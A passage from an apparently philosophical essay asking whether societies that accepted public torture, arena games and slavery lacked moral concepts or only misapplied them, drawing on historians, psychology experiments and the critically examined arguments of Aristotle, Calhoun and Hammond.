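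The Dutch historian Pieter Spierenburg disagreed in *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), which draws heavily on records from Amsterdam. He argued that sensibilities really did change, first among elites, who came to dislike the sight of violence as states became more secure and daily life more peaceful. He found growing revulsion at mutilation as early as 1550 to 1650. His explanation for the change is less convincing than his evidence that it happened. Also, people may become disgusted by the sight of blood without coming to believe that bloodshed is wrong, since moving executions behind a wall would satisfy the disgust.

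In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), Lynn Hunt gave sympathy a larger role. According to the London Review of Books, she argued that people had to see one another as separate individuals and feel what it was like to be someone else. She thought novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), trained readers to do this with servants and other people unlike themselves. The American Prospect quotes her claim that accounts of torture also produced this "imagined empathy" through new views of pain.

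The timing is a problem for Hunt's theory, because Frederick the Great restricted judicial torture in Prussia in June 1740, some months before *Pamela* appeared, and the revulsion that Spierenburg found in Amsterdam is older still. The legal historian John Langbein argues that judicial torture declined because courts had gained the power to impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence, so they needed fewer confessions. Reviewers have also doubted that reading novels changed politics, and Hunt acknowledges that the new rights did not extend to women, although the heroines of these novels were women.

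Muyart's case for cruelty raises another difficulty, because it rested on the assumption that people feel for a man in pain. Someone can have plenty of empathy and still think that a murderer should suffer. If Hunt is right that people became more sympathetic, this may have changed how much weight they gave to a criminal's pain, but it would not follow that earlier people had failed to grasp that causing pain needs a justification.

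### Outweighing and cancelling

Two moral views could lead someone to approve of Damiens's punishment. On the first, his agony counted against the punishment, but his guilt and the safety of the kingdom counted for more. The torture was then pro tanto wrong but right on balance. On the second, his guilt meant that his agony did not count against the punishment at all. Someone who holds the second view may even think it good in itself that the guilty suffer.

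Neither view contradicts any of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's moral fixed points. Their list includes the claims that killing for recreation and humiliating people simply for pleasure are wrong, but not the claim that causing agony always counts against an act. Someone who thinks a sufferer's guilt removes the objection to causing agony rejects that broader claim. But some philosophers still argue that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is therefore not bad, and few of their opponents accuse them of not understanding the word "wrong".

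A supporter of Damiens's sentence who learned that the court had the wrong man would have to change his mind or find another reason for the sentence. A soldier who kills captives for sport and thinks nothing counts against it would not care if someone proved his captive innocent, because he is not killing to punish guilt or avert a public danger.

It is harder to tell whether a particular defender thought that desert outweighed the badness of suffering or cancelled it. One clue is what people did when pain had no further use. French judges often added a secret clause to a sentence, called a *retentum*, which told the executioner to strangle the condemned man before or during the worst of the torture. The crowd still saw a terrible punishment, but the man felt less of it. Judges who did this presumably thought that his pain still mattered. Damiens received no such mercy, and Le Breton's order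 to keep trying with the horses suggests that he either saw suffering as the purpose of the punishment or was afraid to depart from the sentence.

*Toward a Theory of Peace*, a study of how societies have abandoned violent practices, supports the idea of outweighing more generally. It compares war with ritual cannibalism, human sacrifice, slavery and physical punishment, and argues that people usually considered such acts wrong outside the approved setting and excused them within it as a means to a greater good. But the study defines socially sanctioned violence partly by this attitude, so its examples cannot show how common the attitude was. The details of French law are better evidence. Muyart wanted a "just proportion" between the crime and the punishment, which makes sense only if it is possible to hurt a criminal too much.

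A defender of public torture might have said that other considerations outweighed the victim's agony, but if no amount of agony would ever have seemed excessive to him, he gave it no real weight. Some officials may have recited the accepted reasons for a practice they never thought about. They may still have had the concept of wrongness, but we could learn little from those reasons about how well they understood it.

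### Spectators who enjoyed it

These justifications explain why someone might approve of the execution, but not why he would enjoy it. The diarist Samuel Pepys went to Charing Cross in October 1660 to see Major-General Thomas Harrison hanged, drawn and quartered. He joked that Harrison looked as cheerful as any man could in that condition, and then took two acquaintances to a tavern for oysters. Liberty Fund (2022) counts about a dozen executions that Pepys attended during the ten years of his diary, and concludes that he saw them as just another public entertainment.

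The fixed point is about killing people for recreation. The state killed Harrison because he had signed Charles I's death warrant, so his death was not recreational slaughter, even if spectators enjoyed it. Pepys knew why Harrison was killed. In the same entry, he recalls that he had also seen the king beheaded, and he calls Harrison's blood the first shed in revenge for it.

Christian thinkers had long distinguished two kinds of pleasure in punishment. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, but not in the suffering of the damned as such. An eighteenth-century spectator could have described his feelings in the same way, though he might have mistaken pleasure in the suffering for love of justice, as people easily do.

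One way to tell the difference is to look at how crowds behaved when they thought a sentence unjust. Foucault describes a disturbance in Paris in 1761, four years after Damiens died, over a servant condemned to death for stealing a piece of cloth from her master. Local people turned on the master and attacked his shop, and the authorities eventually pardoned her. If they had only wanted to watch someone die, they would have had no reason to object. Not everyone at the Place de Grève would have joined them, but Parisians clearly did not regard every execution as entertainment.

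The charge of incompetence is most plausible against a spectator who did not care whether the victim was guilty. He might think that a good show was reason enough to torture anyone, and that nothing counted against it. Such people may have existed, but we cannot identify any in the surviving accounts. Casanova's friend at the window was appallingly indifferent, but he paid so little attention to Damiens that we cannot say he judged the torture permissible.

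### Modern evidence on approving of harm

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence has moral motives. As evidence, they survey many practices, including war, torture, honour killings and human sacrifice, in which people hurt others because they feel they ought to. In their theory, people use violence to regulate relationships, for instance to protect their group, enforce a hierarchy, get even, or give someone what he deserves. The execution of a man who had attacked his king fits this theory well.

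Critics object that the theory counts too much as moral. If any wish to maintain a relationship qualifies, a husband who beats his wife to keep her obedient has a moral motive, and it is hard to say what would refute the theory. The survey also depends on what perpetrators say about themselves, and they have good reason to present greed or anger as duty. Finally, a person could feel driven to punish without having the concept of wrongness, so his motive does not settle whether he had it. The reasons he gives and how he treats other cases are better evidence of that.

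Psychologists have also asked living people about harms in the past. Their experiments grew out of the work of Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral rules from conventions. In his tradition, people think a moral rule, such as the one against hitting, holds everywhere, whatever the authorities say, but that a teacher can suspend a convention, such as a rule about talking in class. A historian might use this distinction as a test of moral understanding. By that test, people who thought torture acceptable because the king had ordered it would seem to have treated cruelty as a matter of convention.

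Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, found that many modern adults fail this test. They recruited 1,635 people online and showed each of them one pair of stories. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch, in one story 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal, and in the other in 2004. *On the Morality of Harm* (Stich, Fessler and Kelly, 2009) reports that about 10 per cent said the modern whipping was OK and about 50 per cent said the old one was.

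Permission made a large difference in other stories. When military authorities allowed trainers to physically abuse elite soldiers in mock interrogations, 58 per cent of participants called it OK, compared with only 9 per cent when the authorities had forbidden it. Far fewer participants accepted slavery, with 11 per cent accepting it in stories about Greece and Rome and 7 per cent in stories about the American South.

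The result for whipping may be too high. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza repeated part of the study and found that 16 per cent of participants condemned the modern whipping but accepted the old one, compared with 41 per cent originally. Stich and colleagues point out that the new samples were a fifth to a sixth as large. Some participants may also have understood the question as a historical one about whether people at the time considered whipping acceptable.

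Other critics have proposed explanations directly relevant to Damiens. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, observes that the sailor is punished for an offence. People may think that authorities can decide how to punish the guilty but cannot make it right to hurt the innocent. Ben Fraser suggests that participants thought whipping was once the only way to keep a ship safe. On either explanation, participants applied an ordinary moral principle to what they took to be different circumstances, much as Muyart did.

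In 2012, Katinka Quintelier, Daniel Fessler and Delphine De Smet tested Fraser's suggestion by setting both versions of the story on a cargo ship in 2010. The accepted punishment was whipping in one version and withholding food in the other. Participants were still more likely to permit the whipping where it was customary. *Confounds in moral/conventional studies* (Quintelier and Fessler 2015) reports that participants' reasons showed no sign that they were thinking about safety. This suggests that custom itself affects people's judgements, but Rosas's explanation is still possible, because the sailor was guilty in both versions.

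In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) read seven short stories about acts such as theft, rape and wife-beating to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Indonesia and the Pacific. Most of the victims in the stories had done nothing to deserve harm. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. On average, about 95 per cent rated the acts bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked how bad each act would be if an authority had said it was not bad, or if it had happened long ago or far away. Distance in time and space made condemnation milder in all seven societies, and an authority's approval clearly did so in four.

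Piazza and Sousa replied that only a minority of participants softened their judgements, and fewer still came to think the act was not wrong. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, answered that they had never predicted that people would find distant wrongs acceptable. They also showed that, for acts in the distant past, participants who softened their judgements outnumbered those who hardened them by more than nine to one.

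The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that distance and authority make harm seem much more acceptable when the victim is a wrongdoer. They also show that people whom nobody would accuse of lacking moral concepts sometimes approve of serious harm. Five lashes are very different from what happened to Damiens, and approving of a whipping in a story has no consequences. But a Parisian in 1757 had heard from his king, his courts and many of his priests that the man on the scaffold deserved to suffer. We should expect this to have influenced his judgement, since much weaker influences affect the judgement of people today.

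People today also tend to look for such a justification when they hear that a stranger approves of cruelty. In earlier experiments, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. Participants were less inclined to say that someone must be mistaken when the person who approved of the stabbing came from an isolated Amazonian tribe than when he was a fellow American. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the tribesman had understood the act differently, perhaps as part of a ritual to which the victim had agreed, or as the punishment of a criminal. They repeated the study with 615 people, asked them about this, and found support for their suspicion. When they changed the stories to address such misunderstandings, most participants said the person who approved of the harm was wrong.

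## Defenders of slavery and the arguments they gave

Defenders of slavery left speeches, sermons and whole books, often in reply to people who called slavery unjust, whereas Romans who enjoyed the arena left almost nothing in its defence. If slavery's defenders lacked moral concepts or grasped them poorly, it should show in their arguments.

### Aristotle's theory of natural slavery

Aristotle's brief defence of slavery, near the start of the *Politics*, begins with his opponents' view. He reports that some people think it contrary to nature to be a master. They say that only convention makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is therefore unjust, because it rests on force. In *Shame and Necessity*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1993) cites other traces of this opinion, including the orator Alcidamas's reported statement that "nature never made anyone a slave". So Greeks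 had already objected to slavery on moral grounds when Aristotle wrote his defence.

His answer has roughly four steps:

1. A household needs tools, and some of them have to be living tools, that is, slaves.
2. Some people are slaves by nature. They can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves.
3. Such people are better off with a master to think for them.
4. So slavery is both useful and just for them.

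The need for tools shows at most that somebody has to be a slave. Williams explains why Aristotle had to show more than this. In Aristotle's physics, it takes force to make a thing go against its nature, such as moving a stone upwards. Anyone capable of a free life would have to be forced into slavery, which would then be unjust for the reason his opponents gave. He could therefore defend slavery only by finding people whose nature it suited. On this reading, Aristotle shared his opponents' standard of justice and tried to show that slavery could meet it.

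Aristotle thought natural slaves were easy to find. He writes in the *Politics* that from the hour of birth some "are marked out for subjection, others for rule". According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Defense of Slavery* (2019), he believed that the difference between the minds of slaves and free men showed in their bodies. But he admitted that slaves often have the bodies of free men.

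Other parts of his work fit the theory badly too. He classes natural slaves as tools, but they have to understand instructions and can have better or worse characters. Later in the *Politics*, he recommends offering all slaves their freedom as a reward, which would be a strange reward for people who were better off with a master. In his will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserves, he also arranged for several of his own slaves to go free.

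Aristotle made a moral mistake as well as a factual one. He thought that a person's inability to deliberate entitles someone else to use him. An adult who cannot plan his own life may need a guardian, but it doesn't follow that anyone may own him, sell him or live off his work. Aristotle says elsewhere in the *Politics* that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's.

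Despite that mistake, Aristotle recognised that enslavement could be unjust. Greek custom let the victors in a war enslave the people they captured. In his chapter on this custom (available in English on IntraText), he asks, "what if the cause of the war be unjust?" He adds that nobody would call a man a slave if he did not deserve to be one, and that Greeks preferred to use the word only for barbarians, people who did not speak Greek. His theory therefore implied that some of the slavery around him was unjust. He could hardly have drawn this distinction without the concept of injustice.

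### Slavery as a necessity

Williams argues that few other Greeks shared Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature. Most considered slavery a disaster that could happen to anyone. In the *Iliad*, the Trojan prince Hector dreads above all that some Greek will take his wife away as a slave to work at another woman's loom. Greeks recognised that any rational person would complain of being enslaved, whereas people who think a punishment just think the criminal has no real ground for complaint.

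In Williams's view, most Greeks thought slavery was necessary rather than just. They could not imagine keeping the life they valued without it, so they rarely asked whether it was just. He writes that social and economic necessity "immobilised" considerations of justice. He says that we may use moral ideas against slavery that the Greeks did not have, but we do not need them to reject it. The Greeks knew that slavery rested on force and that luck decided who suffered it.

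If Williams is right, the ordinary Athenian had the concepts he needed to condemn slavery but had never seriously considered whether it was permissible, so neither the incompetence diagnosis nor the error diagnosis describes him very well. His clearest error was to think that a good life in a city was impossible without slaves. Wilson says that groundless fears kept slavery going, including the related fear that art and science would end without a leisured class.

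Necessity is a better explanation of why nobody campaigned to abolish slavery than of how individual owners behaved. An Athenian could free his own slaves without waiting for society to change, and by the fourth century BCE many did. No one's way of life depended on the rule that courts could hear a slave's evidence only if he had been tortured first. Williams also has to rely on literature written by free men, who had an interest in not raising the question and may have found necessity a convenient answer.

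Roman lawyers came closer to stating the problem. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law of nations that subjects one person to another's ownership "contrary to nature". Ulpian, another jurist, wrote that under natural law everyone would be born free. Both statements appear in the *Digest*, the collection of Roman legal writing that the emperor Justinian's lawyers completed in 533. Williams mentions a rule in the *Digest* that a child was free if the mother had been free when she conceived, even if she had since become a slave. The stated reason was that the mother's adversity should not harm her unborn child, so the lawyers plainly regarded enslavement as a misfortune.

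When the Roman jurists called slavery contrary to nature, they may have meant only that human beings had invented it, not that it was wrong. No Roman judge freed anyone on this ground. Aristotle's opponents had started from much the same premise and concluded that slavery was unjust, but the jurists did not draw that conclusion, even though the premise was in their own textbooks.

### Calhoun, Hammond and Fitzhugh

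By the 1830s, American slaveholders could not avoid the question of whether slavery was wrong, because abolitionists were sending Congress thousands of petitions that called it sinful. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, replied in a speech on 6 February 1837, which the website Causes of the Civil War reprints as *Senator John C. Calhoun speaks of slavery as "a positive good"*.

Calhoun argues that slavery is good for both races. He claims that in every wealthy and civilised society, one part of the population has lived on the labour of another, and that the South treats its labourers more kindly than other places do. He says enslaved Africans have become more civilised than their ancestors ever were, and he takes their growing numbers as proof that they are happy. He claims that a sick or elderly slave lives among family and friends under a master's care, while a European pauper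 dies in a poorhouse. He also says that white Southerners have not degenerated, and that slavery spares them the conflict between labour and capital that troubles the North. He adds that two races so different could not live together on other terms without bloodshed.

James Henry Hammond, a planter and former governor of South Carolina, defended slavery more fully in 1845, in letters to Thomas Clarkson, an Englishman who had helped to end the British slave trade. In *Slavery in the Light of Political Science*, Hammond tells Clarkson that he conscientiously believes slavery to be "a moral and humane institution". Much of the first letter is about the Bible. The tenth commandment forbids coveting a neighbour's manservant or maidservant, and Leviticus lets the Israelites buy "bondmen forever" from other peoples. Hammond infers from these passages that God approves of slavery. If scripture condemned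 it, he says, every slaveholder would be bound to free his slaves.

Hammond also had to explain how anyone could own people whose ancestors had been kidnapped. He does not defend the slave trade, admits that it involved cruel kidnapping, and says he shudders at the crime of "manstealing". But he argues that long possession can turn a bad title into a good one. He says no one expects English landowners to give back estates that Norman conquerors took by violence, or New England farmers to give back land that settlers took from Native Americans.

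Like Calhoun, Hammond said slaves lived better than free workers. He called them the happiest three million people under the sun and cited their population growth and low rates of suicide and insanity. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, took this comparison further in two books of the 1850s, *Sociology for the South* and *Cannibals All!* He argued that employers exploited free workers without having to look after them, so slavery was in principle the best condition for most labourers, including white ones.

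### Which premises carry the argument

Many of these premises are false factual claims. Enslaved people were capable of running their own lives, and they were not the happiest people on earth. Population growth doesn't prove happiness, especially when owners profited from births. Calhoun and Hammond need claims like these to argue that slavery benefits the slave. Without them, their case for slavery as a "positive good" shows only that it benefits the owners.

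The argument from scripture does not depend on these facts. If God has permitted slavery, it is permissible whether or not slaves are happy, and Hammond says he could end his defence there. Many abolitionists shared his assumption that God does not permit what is wrong, but disputed his reading of the Bible. To disagree about this, both sides had to understand what it would mean for slavery to be a sin.

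But scripture does not justify as much as Hammond needs it to. The passages he quotes do not mention Africans, and he does not rely on scripture alone but also writes many pages about food, punishment and family life. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, did something similar in a tract available on the website Documenting the American South. He sets out to show that God sanctioned slavery, wrote it into Israel's laws and regulated it through Jesus, but he also says that slavery "is full of mercy", which he would not have needed to add if God's approval had seemed enough to his readers.

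The argument from property is even weaker. Long possession may give someone a right to land, but only because land can be owned, and abolitionists denied that people can be. Even if long possession could give someone a right to a person, the argument would fail, because a child born on a plantation in 1840 had her freedom taken by her owner at birth, not centuries earlier.

Most of the moral principles that Calhoun and Hammond state openly are ordinary: a good institution benefits the people in it, the strong should care for the weak, and the innocent should not suffer needlessly. Hammond accepts that he is "bound to treat humanely" the people he owns, whom he calls fellow creatures. He says a master who overworks or underfeeds his slaves loses the respect of his neighbours.

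Defenders of slavery mostly leave unstated their worst moral assumption, that white people's wealth and safety outweigh black people's freedom. Calhoun comes close to saying it when he argues that slavery, "good or bad", has become so much a part of the South that destroying it would destroy "us as a people". He evidently did not count the slaves among "us". Hammond admits that free labour would be cheaper in a crowded country like England, and says that on those terms he would give up his slaves "without a word". If he had really kept slaves for their own good, he would not have been willing to give them up to save money.

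So the public case for slavery rested mostly on false factual claims, supported by a limit on whom moral principles covered. Both suggest that its defenders were mistaken rather than lacking moral concepts. Historians disagree about how far slaveholders believed their own arguments, but *Defending Slavery*, a textbook account from The American Promise, concludes that they were rationalising their interests and "also believed what they said".

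Hammond tells Clarkson that he cannot remember "any single moral truth universally acknowledged". This seems to count against Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that the moral fixed points have near-universal endorsement. But Hammond says it in a passage about why he dislikes abstractions, and a few pages later he appeals to duties of kindness and honesty as if nobody could doubt them.

### What slaveholders admitted

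Some slaveholders said that slavery was wrong. Thomas Jefferson, in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1787), describes the relationship between master and slave as "the most unremitting despotism on the one part" and degrading submission on the other, and worries that children learn to imitate it. He writes that he trembles for his country when he remembers that God is just. Ploughshares' *Notes on the State of Virginia*, an essay on the book, observes that Jefferson pictured divine justice as masters and slaves changing places.

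Jefferson owned more than 600 people during his life and freed very few of them. In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he suggested that black people were inferior and wanted to send them out of the country once they were free. But he did not think inferiority would justify slavery. In 1809 he wrote to the French bishop Henri Grégoire that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people or their property. Jefferson clearly understood that slavery was wrong and practised it anyway, which shows weakness or selfishness more than confusion about concepts.

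Jefferson's admissions cannot show what Calhoun and Hammond understood, because both men disagreed with him. Hammond calls Jefferson's claim that all men are born equal "ridiculously absurd". He had to understand the claim to reject it, but his rejection does not show that he secretly believed it.

Hammond had sexual relationships with an enslaved woman, Sally Johnson, and later with her daughter Louisa, whom he began abusing when she was about twelve. In 1856 he wrote privately to his son Harry about the two women and the children he thought might be his or Harry's. He asked Harry never to let Louisa or any of these children become the slaves of strangers, and said that slavery within the family would be their happiest condition on earth. He seems to have half believed his own defense of slavery, since he thought freedom in the North would be cruel to them. But he also knew that a slave's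 treatment depended entirely on her owner, although he had told Clarkson in print that cruel masters were rare.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, argued that slaveholders had already conceded in their laws that a slave is a man. He therefore refused to argue the point in a speech in Rochester, New York, in July 1852 (edited by the Frederick Douglass Papers Project). Virginia, he said, punished black people with death for seventy-two crimes, but white people for only two of them. He added that states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, but had no such laws about cattle.

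Hammond's explanation of the laws against teaching slaves to read supports Douglass. He says that slaves who could read would read abolitionist writings "stimulating them to cut our throats". He feared that slaves could follow an argument and act on it. This fear is also hard to reconcile with his claim that they were happier than anyone else. So the slaveholders' scope restriction resembled the Roman one, in that they knew their victims were persons but ranked them below other persons.

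### The reversal test

In the same speech, Douglass says there is not a man alive "that does not know that slavery is wrong for him". With the words "for him", he says only that nobody would accept slavery for himself, not that everyone knows it is wrong for others.

In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, an undated fragment from about 1854, Abraham Lincoln tests arguments for slavery by applying them to the enslaver. He asks why, if A can prove that he may enslave B, B may not "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A. If lighter skin gives A the right to enslave B, A must become the slave of the first man he meets whose skin is lighter than his. If greater intelligence gives him the right, he must become the slave of the first man he meets who is more intelligent. If self-interest gives him the right, anyone who would profit from enslaving A may do so.

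The test generalizes the defender's reason and applies it to him. He can then accept his own enslavement, give up the reason, or find another difference between himself and the slave. For a similar purpose, R. M. Hare later asked people to imagine themselves in the victim's place.

Lincoln's version has gaps. Aristotle thought that natural slaves fell below a threshold because they could not deliberate at all. He never said that the cleverer of two men may enslave the other, and by his reasoning even a genius could not justly enslave someone above the threshold. Calhoun could have replied similarly that he was talking about races, not individuals. But an enslaved person as able as Douglass would then have been above any reasonable threshold and should have been free, and no Southern state freed people for their intelligence.

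A defender of slavery can also accept the result. Fitzhugh came closest, since he was willing to see white workers enslaved, but he never suggested that he should be enslaved himself. A defender who relies on scripture can say that God decides who may own whom. Lincoln, in *Fragment of Notes on Pro-slavery Theology*, answers this with the case of Frederick Ross, a minister who had defended slavery. God gives no audible answer about whether Ross's slave should go free, so Ross has to decide, and he does so while sitting in the shade and eating bread that the slave has earned in the sun. Because Ross benefits from the slave's work, there is good reason not to trust his judgement, though this does not prove that he is wrong about God's will.

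In the same fragment, Lincoln gives a better reply to the argument from inferiority. Even if black people had received fewer gifts from nature, he says, justice would require the opposite of slavery, because it is wrong to take from someone the little he has. This reply also works against Aristotle's threshold.

Lincoln also says that slavery is the only good thing "which no man ever seeks the good of, for himself". In *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*, he says that the people who fill volumes with praise of slavery never ask to become slaves. This argument is weaker than it sounds. Most adults don't want a legal guardian but think small children need one. Calhoun likewise thought slavery was good only for people unlike himself, so his unwillingness to be a slave does not contradict his theory.

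Calhoun evidently had the concept of being wronged and could apply it to his own enslavement. He warned the Senate that if abolitionists got their way, black people and their Northern allies "would be the masters, and we the slaves". He expected his listeners to find this terrifying, though he called slavery kind and civilising in the same speech. Fear alone would not show that he thought his enslavement would be wrong, but he also spoke of Southerners' rights and of enemies trampling them underfoot, which is how people talk about injustice.

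So the test is good evidence that a defender of slavery had the moral concept he needed to condemn what he did to his slaves. He only had to apply it to people whom he had wrongly set apart. The test is much weaker evidence that he secretly knew he was doing wrong, because he may have sincerely believed in a relevant difference between himself and them. It also cannot show by itself that slavery is wrong. It shows that a defender who would resent his own enslavement needs such a difference to justify slavery, and other evidence has to show that there is none.

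### What enslaved people said

Lincoln remarks that nobody thinks of asking the slave's opinion. Philosophers who write about what past societies believed often leave it out too. The objection from history is that whole societies denied basic moral truths, but by Hammond's own estimate, slaves were nearly half the population of the slaveholding states, and in South Carolina they were the majority. If most of them thought slavery wrong, then South Carolina as a whole did not believe it was right, even though its slave owners did.

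Enslaved people had little chance to publish, but some of their statements survive. In 1774 a group of black people in Massachusetts petitioned the governor, Thomas Gage, and the legislature for their freedom. They wrote that they had a natural right to it in common with all other men, and that they had never forfeited it by any agreement. They asked how a slave could do his duty as a husband or a parent when someone else could take him from his family. They used the moral concepts of the people they addressed, and pointed out an implication those people had missed or ignored.

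Owners also unintentionally recorded evidence against the claim that slaves were the happiest people on earth. Hammond says that masters used chains almost only on slaves who ran away, and that he and his neighbours had come to rely more on "the power of fear".

Much less survives from the ancient world. A lead tablet from Athens, from the fourth century BCE, carries a letter in which someone called Lesis begs his mother to go to his masters and find him something better. He writes that he is dying in a foundry, that a wicked man has charge of him, and that he is being whipped. Lesis may have been a slave or a free apprentice. Either way, he blames a particular man for wronging him but doesn't say whether anyone should have masters.

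Someone could object to his own slavery without objecting to slavery in general. In the 130s BCE, slaves in Sicily rebelled under a leader called Eunus, who made himself king. According to the historian Diodorus, Eunus killed many of the free people he captured and put skilled metalworkers to work in chains. The rebels certainly knew, in Douglass's phrase, that slavery was wrong for them, but this did not make them abolitionists.

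Some enslaved people may have accepted part of what slavery's defenders said about them. Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* (2001) mentions a former American slave who hoped to go to heaven with her white folks, "just to wait on them". We should be careful with such remarks, because many come from interviews that white Southerners conducted in the 1930s, when black interviewees had good reason to say what the interviewer wanted to hear. But it would be surprising if a lifetime of instruction had never convinced anyone. The scholars Benson cites think that some slaves partly accepted the justifications for slavery but that none accepted them completely.

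### Choosing not to know

If defenders of slavery had the right concepts and lived among people who objected, we need to explain how they kept their false beliefs. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams offers one explanation, which she calls affected ignorance. Benson quotes her description of it as "a choice not to know something that is morally important" and that would otherwise be easy to know. Moody-Adams developed the idea in the 1990s against the view that a culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong. She argues that when people fail to see this, we usually have plenty of evidence that they had reasons not to look and none that they were unable to see it.

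Some American defenders of slavery avoided inquiry into it. Calhoun opposed even receiving the abolitionists' petitions, because he argued that the most unquestionable right "may be rendered doubtful" once people debate it. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives had rules that set such petitions aside without discussion. Hammond said he could not examine the abolitionists' reports of cruelty in detail, since this "would be disgusting, and of little avail", and added that he knew nothing of the cases. Such affected ignorance counts against the incompetence diagnosis, because people who avoid an inquiry usually have some idea of the moral conclusion they would reach.

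Benson accepts that ignorance is often affected but thinks Moody-Adams goes too far. He points out that Aristotle examined the objections to slavery and tried to answer them, but still got it wrong. Benson suggests that Aristotle may have had little access to evidence of slaves' abilities, because oppression hides such evidence and an aristocrat did not work beside slaves.

This defence of Aristotle is only partly convincing. He had slaves in his own household and knew some of them well enough to name them in his will. There was also plenty of public evidence that slaves could deliberate. Williams reports that among the builders of the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis, whose status we know, twenty-four were citizens, forty-two were resident foreigners and twenty were slaves. The slaves were skilled craftsmen, and all workers on a daily wage received the same pay. Aristotle could have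 noticed such evidence, but he may have seen what his theory led him to expect, as people often do, without deciding to avoid the truth.

Benson's better example is a man born into slavery in Greece who thinks slavery is reasonable. Benson grants that this man also had reasons not to question slavery, since he had little to gain by doing so. But the man had grown up thinking of himself as another person's equipment, so Benson finds it much harder to believe that he chose his ignorance. Moody-Adams says that anyone who has learned a language can imagine a world without slaves, since they can form the sentence "There are no slaves". Benson replies that this is not enough. Aristotle could describe a world in which tools worked by themselves, but this did not help him see how a real city could do without slavery. According to Benson, the slave would need to think of slavery as an institution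 that people could discuss and change, but his upbringing had taught him to regard it as a fact of nature.

Whether such a man could fairly be expected to know better is a question about blame, and the answer is different for his owner. His case also shows how a person's thinking might really be limited. Some Greeks regarded slavery as a mere convention, but he might never have met one of them. He would then have lacked an idea about how societies work, although he could still have known that his master wronged him by beating him for something another slave did.

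## Moral concepts that past societies may have lacked

Benson's slave may have lacked the concept of an institution that people could change. Missing concepts like this one are the best case for the incompetence diagnosis.

The claim that a past society "did not have the concept" may mean that its members had no moral concepts at all. This is plainly false of Rome, eighteenth-century France and the American South, where people constantly accused one another of injustice. The claim may also mean that they had the concept but applied it narrowly. A planter, for example, might know what injustice was but not think he could treat a slave unjustly. The error diagnosis explains this scope restriction well, although Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would say that some cases involve a confused grasp of wrongness.

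A more promising claim is that the society lacked one particular concept, such as the concept of a human right. This supports the incompetence diagnosis only if people needed that concept to see that what they did was wrong. Romans had no concept of a breach of the Geneva Conventions, but they could still see what was wrong with killing prisoners for fun.

### The developmental thesis

In *The Arena Games in the Roman Empire*, the sociologist Oesterdiekhoff (2009) argues that adults in all pre-modern societies stopped at a stage of mental development that children in modern societies pass through, and that this explains the games.

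Oesterdiekhoff starts from Jean Piaget's theory that children can reason about visible things before they can reason abstractly. In one of Piaget's tests, someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, and young children think there is now more water. Oesterdiekhoff says that many adults in pre-modern cultures make the same mistake, and points to more than 1,000 studies in over 100 cultures. He adds that these populations score between 50 and 75 on IQ tests on which the British average is 100.

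For morality, Oesterdiekhoff relies on Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man may steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted their reasons into six stages, from self-interest through pleasing others and obeying the law to general principles. According to Oesterdiekhoff, adults in pre-industrial societies never get past the third stage, pleasing people they know. He infers that Roman spectators identified with the victor and could not consider the victim's point of view at the same time.

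Even if all this were true, it would not show that Romans lacked moral concepts. Oesterdiekhoff quotes a ten-year-old's answer as typical of the lower stages. The boy says the theft would be right if the man loves his wife, and that the pharmacist should go to prison for charging so much. His moral reasoning is crude, but he has a concept of what is right and thinks people can deserve punishment.

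It is also doubtful that tests of living people can show which stage ancient people reached. Oesterdiekhoff himself says that schooling largely determines the stage adults reach, so the tests may mostly measure schooling. Roman senators were educated, and some wrote philosophy and law, yet they watched the arena games from the front rows.

Oesterdiekhoff's modern evidence also weakens his explanation. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 per cent of participants gave what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts to a person in another room. Oesterdiekhoff reports that 75 per cent of those who reasoned from general principles refused to give shocks, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. But the participants were twentieth-century Americans, and by his own figures only about a fifth of adults in industrial societies reach the fifth stage. If most modern adults also reason in the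 way he associates with a readiness to torture, something else must explain why modern societies have no arenas.

Oesterdiekhoff calls it unthinkable that a modern crowd would cheer such killings. But in 1916 a crowd of 10,000 or more in Waco, Texas, watched a mob torture and burn a black teenager, Jesse Washington. Oesterdiekhoff attributes the cruelty of the world wars to "only half-modernized mentalities". He could say the same about Waco, but then it is hard to see what would count against his theory.

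He concedes that Seneca and the Christian writer Tertullian condemned the cruelty of the games, and that spectators sometimes pitied a particular victim. He answers that pre-modern people could feel such pity but could not form a general rule against killing people for entertainment. But Seneca's complaint about slaughtering people for sport relies on such a rule, which he reached without a modern education.

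### Equal rights

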